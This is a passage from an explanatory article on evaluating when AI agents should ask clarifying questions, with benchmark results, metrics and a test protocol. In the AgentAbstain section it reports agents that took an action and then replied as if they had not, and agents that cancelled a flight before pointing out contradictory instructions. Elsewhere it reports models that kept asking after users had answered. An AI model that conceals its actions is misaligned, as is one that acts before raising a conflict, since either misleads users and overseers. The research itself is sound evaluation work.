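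| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pairs right | Net value, question costs 0.1 | Net value, question costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Never asks | None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Selective | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 72% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

F1 also depends on how many tasks need a question. If only ten of the 100 tasks needed one, always asking would score 0.18, so F1 scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. F1 also doesn't include a separate penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent that always asks is more useful than the selective one, which is more useful only when the penalty is above about 0.18.

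*When and What to Ask* (2026) avoids some of this by separately reporting how often a model asks about vague tasks and how often it answers clear ones directly. Both rates are necessary, since *CLEAT* (2026) finds that methods with similar ask rates on vague tasks can differ substantially in how often they make the right decision overall.

When a task has several gaps, the tester has to score each question. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues define precision as the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall as the share of gaps the agent asks about. If a task has five gaps and the agent finds four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its F1 score is 14.5%.

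Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined in an F1 score. On the database tasks, 54% of GPT-5.4's questions were about a gap, but it asked about only 23% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were about one. On code repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower F1 score than GPT-5.4 (30% versus 36%) but solved more tasks (9% versus 1%), probably because it found more of the gaps. The formula also gives full credit for asking the same relevant question twice. Pu and colleagues check separately for repeated questions and for questions about details that the task already states.

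The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a question. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the agent gets credit if it explicitly asks the user for information or permission that the task requires, even if it then carries on without waiting for a reply. It gets no credit for doubts in its private reasoning, optional offers such as "Would you like a hotel too?", or simply stopping work.

### Paired tasks

With paired tasks, like the apartment problems described earlier, an agent gets no credit for always asking or always going ahead. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs set in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. The agent should carry out the task without the change, and ask or refuse when given the one with it. Because the tasks are otherwise identical, a difference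 in the agent's behaviour is probably a response to that change.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same. On average, the models handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59% of those they shouldn't. These scores combine questions with refusals. The best score was 69% of pairs for missing details, where a question is the natural response, and 53% for ambiguous actions.

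The researchers checked what each agent did as well as what it told the user. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then replied as if it hadn't, so a tester who read only the final message would have scored it as fully correct.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

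An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't notice an ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing*, from May 2026, tests these possibilities separately, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. Ten models first judged whether each question was ambiguous. In a separate run, they received only the question, and another model classified their replies as answers, refusals or requests for clarification.

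Most models recognised about 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always answered when given only the question. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate but requests for clarification even rarer, perhaps because the models treated a relevant passage as evidence that the question had a single answer. Many agents search before they reply, so the same effect could keep them from asking.

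The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct answers came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the paper appeared, but developers can run the same comparison on a current model to see whether it needs help noticing ambiguity or asking about it.

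### Counting mistakes in a conversation

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, score whole conversations. Their simulated user has a short list of preferences that together identify one reading of the request. If the agent's answer violates a preference on the list, the user states that preference. If the agent asks about one, the user reveals it. To any other question the user replies, "Please proceed with your best judgment." The researchers count three kinds of mistake:

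- A wrong assumption is a preference that the user has to supply as a correction because the agent didn't ask.
- A repeated question is about something the agent has already asked or the user has already settled.
- An irrelevant question is about something that isn't on the list.

Irrelevant questions count for less early in the conversation, when the agent knows little. Each has a weight of

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,1-r/|P|}}$$

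where I is the number of sensible readings, |P| is the number of preferences on the list and r is how many of them the conversation has settled.

Suppose the Berlin user has to arrive by noon, and the request has three readings. The agent first asks, "Window or aisle?", an irrelevant question with a weight of one third. It then books flight A, and the user says they need to be there by noon, so the booking counts as one wrong assumption. Before rebooking, the agent asks, "So you have to arrive by noon?", which counts as a repeated question. The last penalty is debatable because confirming a detail before buying a nonrefundable ticket is often sensible.

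The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA. The first three columns are averages per conversation.

| | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations without mistakes | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% | 63% |
| Told to clarify ambiguity | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% | 60% |
| Optimised prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% | 65% |

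Telling the model to clarify removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversations. The researchers produced the optimised prompt by having a coding assistant look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations and add instructions to prevent them. Those conversations came from the same three benchmarks as the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

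The effect of the simple instruction also depended on the task. When GPT-5.4 drew charts from tables of data, telling it to clarify raised the share of conversations without mistakes from 20% to 30%, almost as high as the 32% with the optimised prompt. It rarely repeated questions on this task, perhaps because a chart has fewer details to ask about.

The final answers on AmbigQA were about equally accurate with all three prompts. This doesn't show that asking is useless, because the simulated user corrects every wrong assumption in full, so an agent that guesses eventually gets the same information as one that asks.

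### Ask2Decide

A question can be about a real gap and still make no difference to the result. Ask2Decide, the benchmark introduced in *From Questions to Decisions* in November 2026, measures this. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, scheduling jobs and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An "operator", who plays the user, knows the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The agent submits a plan and can revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it.

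In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has to be back by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40 today, but this doesn't change the best plan. The researchers call this kind of look-alike fact a twin.

Software that finds the best possible plan, called a solver, works out which facts matter. A plan that breaks a constraint has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The *regret* of not knowing a fact h is

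$$\Delta_h(S) = \min_{x}\,\max\{\,\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\,\}$$

Here S is the set of hidden facts the agent already knows, θ is the planning problem (not the user's intent), and ℓ is the loss of plan x. The solver takes the problem with and without fact h, searches for the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, and returns that loss.

For example, suppose the flight agent knows that the user cares most about either price or a noon arrival, but not which. In the worst case, flight A loses 0.8, flight B loses 0.7 and flight C loses 0.6. The regret is the lowest of these, 0.6. If flight D is available, the regret is zero. Like the shared-action test, regret doesn't require probabilities but gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one.

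The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, not knowing vehicle 1's return time causes a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. Not knowing about the 25-minute limit on rides causes a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. Some facts affect the result but not the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it.

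The researchers tested four models. "Facts learned" includes the few that the operator volunteered.

| | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | First plans that couldn't work | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
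| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models planned much better when they had all the facts, so most of the loss came from failing to learn them. The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of their irrelevant twins, so they only slightly favored the facts that mattered. This preference disappeared in the main group of larger problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

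Asking about a twin can still be reasonable. Before asking, the agent doesn't know that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, and an answer of 9:00 might have changed the plan. The solver usually compares only the true value with the one in the records, so the test can count a reasonable question as useless. The ban on general questions also makes the task harder than it would be in many workplaces, where a dispatcher would probably answer "Anything unusual today?"

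The main score uses the first plan because a rejection gives the agent information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after it revised its plans. A test that scored only the final plan would give the model credit for the operator's feedback.

### Simulated users and real people

Ask2Decide also reports 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A default simulated operator, a language model with a single prompt, left the fact out in 7% of its replies.

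This difference can make acting first look better than it is. In the earlier flight example, a user who got the wrong flight always told the agent why. Suppose some users say only "That's the wrong flight." When they say this about flight A, the agent learns that price isn't their priority, but it still has to guess whether they care about the noon deadline or the refund. It books flight B, and 40% of these users have to correct it again.

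Acting first leads to an average of 0.50 corrections if every user gives a reason, 0.51 if 7% leave it out, and 0.59 if 43% do. Asking about price first leads to an average of 0.20 regardless of how many leave it out, because once a user has answered "no" and rejected B, only the refund is left. If answering a question burdens the user by 0.1 units, asking is worthwhile when a correction burdens them by more than 0.26 units at the people's omission rate of 43%, or more than 0.32 at the simulated user's rate of 7%. Experiments with simulated users who explain every mistake, such as Dutta and colleagues' test, may therefore underestimate the benefit of asking.

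Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. 33% of DeepSeek's first plans were unworkable with human operators, and 49% were with the default simulated operator. After revisions, the figures were 8% with people and 6% with the simulated operator.

The researchers used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator. Software chooses each type of reaction about as often as people did, one call to a language model selects the facts to reveal, and another writes a reply of typical length. This operator leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and overall its replies are about twice as close to people's as the default operator's. But the agent's final plans were about as good with either simulated operator as with people, so it isn't clear that more realistic replies make the test results more accurate.

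*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 451 people recruited to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-Bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated users tended to give more details at once, stay polite and try another approach when the agent made a mistake, while some participants complained. Prompting GPT-5 mini, one of the simulated users, to act more like the participants made some of its behaviour more realistic but reduced its overall similarity to them.

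Zhou and colleagues also found that participants often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic grading. They considered 71% of the conversations graded as failures to be successes, and 33% of those graded as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A tester should therefore ask participants whether they got what they wanted.

The choice of simulated user also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. With real customers in the United States, the agent succeeded in 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated users predicted results less accurately for the second group. The agent was GPT-4o, which is now outdated, so the size of the gap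 between the groups may have changed, but a test with one standard simulated customer wouldn't detect such a gap.

Simulated users also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Dutta and colleagues' fixed list of preferences reduces this problem. When Phi-4, a small model, played the user, GPT-5.4 was correct 62% of the time with the fixed list and 45% with an ordinary prompt. The fixed list makes a test easier to repeat, but it also makes the replies less like real people's.

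### Why some tests find too few questions and others too many

Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from whether the agent has to notice the gap itself or the prompt points it out, as it does in the apartment problems. The user's wording also affects how often agents ask. On tasks in *PersonaCUABench* that required an action, agents asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review something first, mostly to get confirmation. They asked in 16% of runs when the user told them to go ahead.

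How well a model decides whether to ask also depends on the stage of the conversation. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short conversations with six kinds of simulated user. The model should answer the original request if the user has given a precise answer or refused to say more, and ask again if the user's reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice 92 to 96% of the time after the four kinds of reply that called for another question, but only 37% of the time after a precise answer and 36% after a refusal, because it kept asking. A small Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, choosing correctly 97% of the time after a precise answer and 37% after a vague one. Luo and colleagues conclude that most models ask too little as conversations get longer, but Claude's results don't fit that pattern.

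All of those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models don't consistently ask more. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better than their predecessors at abstaining when they should, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were worse. In *PersonaCUABench*, from October 2026, users often left out requirements in information tasks, but GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs on these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

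An agent can also skip questions it needs to ask and ask ones it doesn't in the same test. The models in *PersonaCUABench* asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with the requirements. A judge that looks only at the wording of questions can easily miss these problems. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that phone agents phrased their questions almost perfectly but often failed to detect when they needed to ask one.

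A relevant question may not help if the agent ignores the answer. When agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked about a missing requirement in an information task, they then met it in 10 of 33 cases (30%). When the original request included the same requirements, agents met 61% of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because agents tend to ask more on harder tasks, but it suggests that testers should check whether agents act on the replies they get.

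### When the user doesn't know the answer

An agent should investigate some missing requirements rather than ask about them. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The researchers judged that an agent could have examined the project to work out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

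In one set of 64 software and research tasks, the user doesn't know all the requirements, but the agent can discover them. For example, a user asks the agent to retry payments that time out. The payment records show that the first attempt has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so they can't warn the agent.

The agents could ask questions, inspect files and run experiments, but the eight strongest models' first-attempt success rates were still 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with complete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 64% to 11%. Of the 100 failed runs that the researchers examined, 72 failed because the agent mishandled evidence. For example, some agents ran a check that revealed the problem but then didn't fix it. A test that rewards a question about every missing detail would therefore encourage agents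 to ask when they should investigate.

### A test protocol

A developer can combine these methods in a fairly small test. It begins with about 50 tasks from real use, each in four versions:

| Version | Flight example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The user says they have to arrive by noon | Book flight B |
| Missing detail matters | The user doesn't mention the deadline, and the search finds flights A, B and C | Ask |
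| Missing detail doesn't matter | The request is the same, but the search also finds flight D | Book flight D |
| Agent can find the detail | The deadline is in the user's calendar | Check the calendar, then book flight B |

The rest of the test has seven steps:

1. Check the tasks before using them. Agents should usually succeed on the complete version and rarely succeed without help when the missing detail matters. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model solved nearly 90% of the time with full information.
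2. Write down everything the simulated user knows, and have it answer only from that list. It should be able to say "I don't know" and "I don't mind". Include one version that explains the agent's mistakes and another that often just says the result is wrong, and use at least two different models to play the user.
3. Run every task several times with the agent's normal prompt, and again with a prompt that tells it to ask if necessary. If the second prompt helps a lot, a better prompt may be all the agent needs.
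4. Save every message and action. Score the first action that is hard to undo, before the user reacts to it, and score the final result separately.
5. Report how often the agent asks in each version of the tasks. Also report how often it both asks when the detail matters and acts without asking when it doesn't. A fixed habit scores zero on this second measure.
6. Sort the questions into those that could change the action, those that couldn't, repeats, and those the request already answers, but count confirmations before irreversible actions separately. Then compare how often the agent succeeds after getting the detail from the user with how often it succeeds on the complete version. Report the number of questions and the number of words the user has to read and write.
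7. Have people do some of the easy and hard tasks from each area of use. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking whether the agents still rank in the same order. Ask the participants whether the result was right and which questions bothered them.

To choose between agents, the developer can subtract the cost of the user's time from the value of each agent's results, then try several estimates of that cost to see whether the choice changes. A success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 tasks and about seven with 200. Repeating the same tasks reduces some of the random variation, but the developer needs more tasks to learn whether the agent asks well about other kinds of request.
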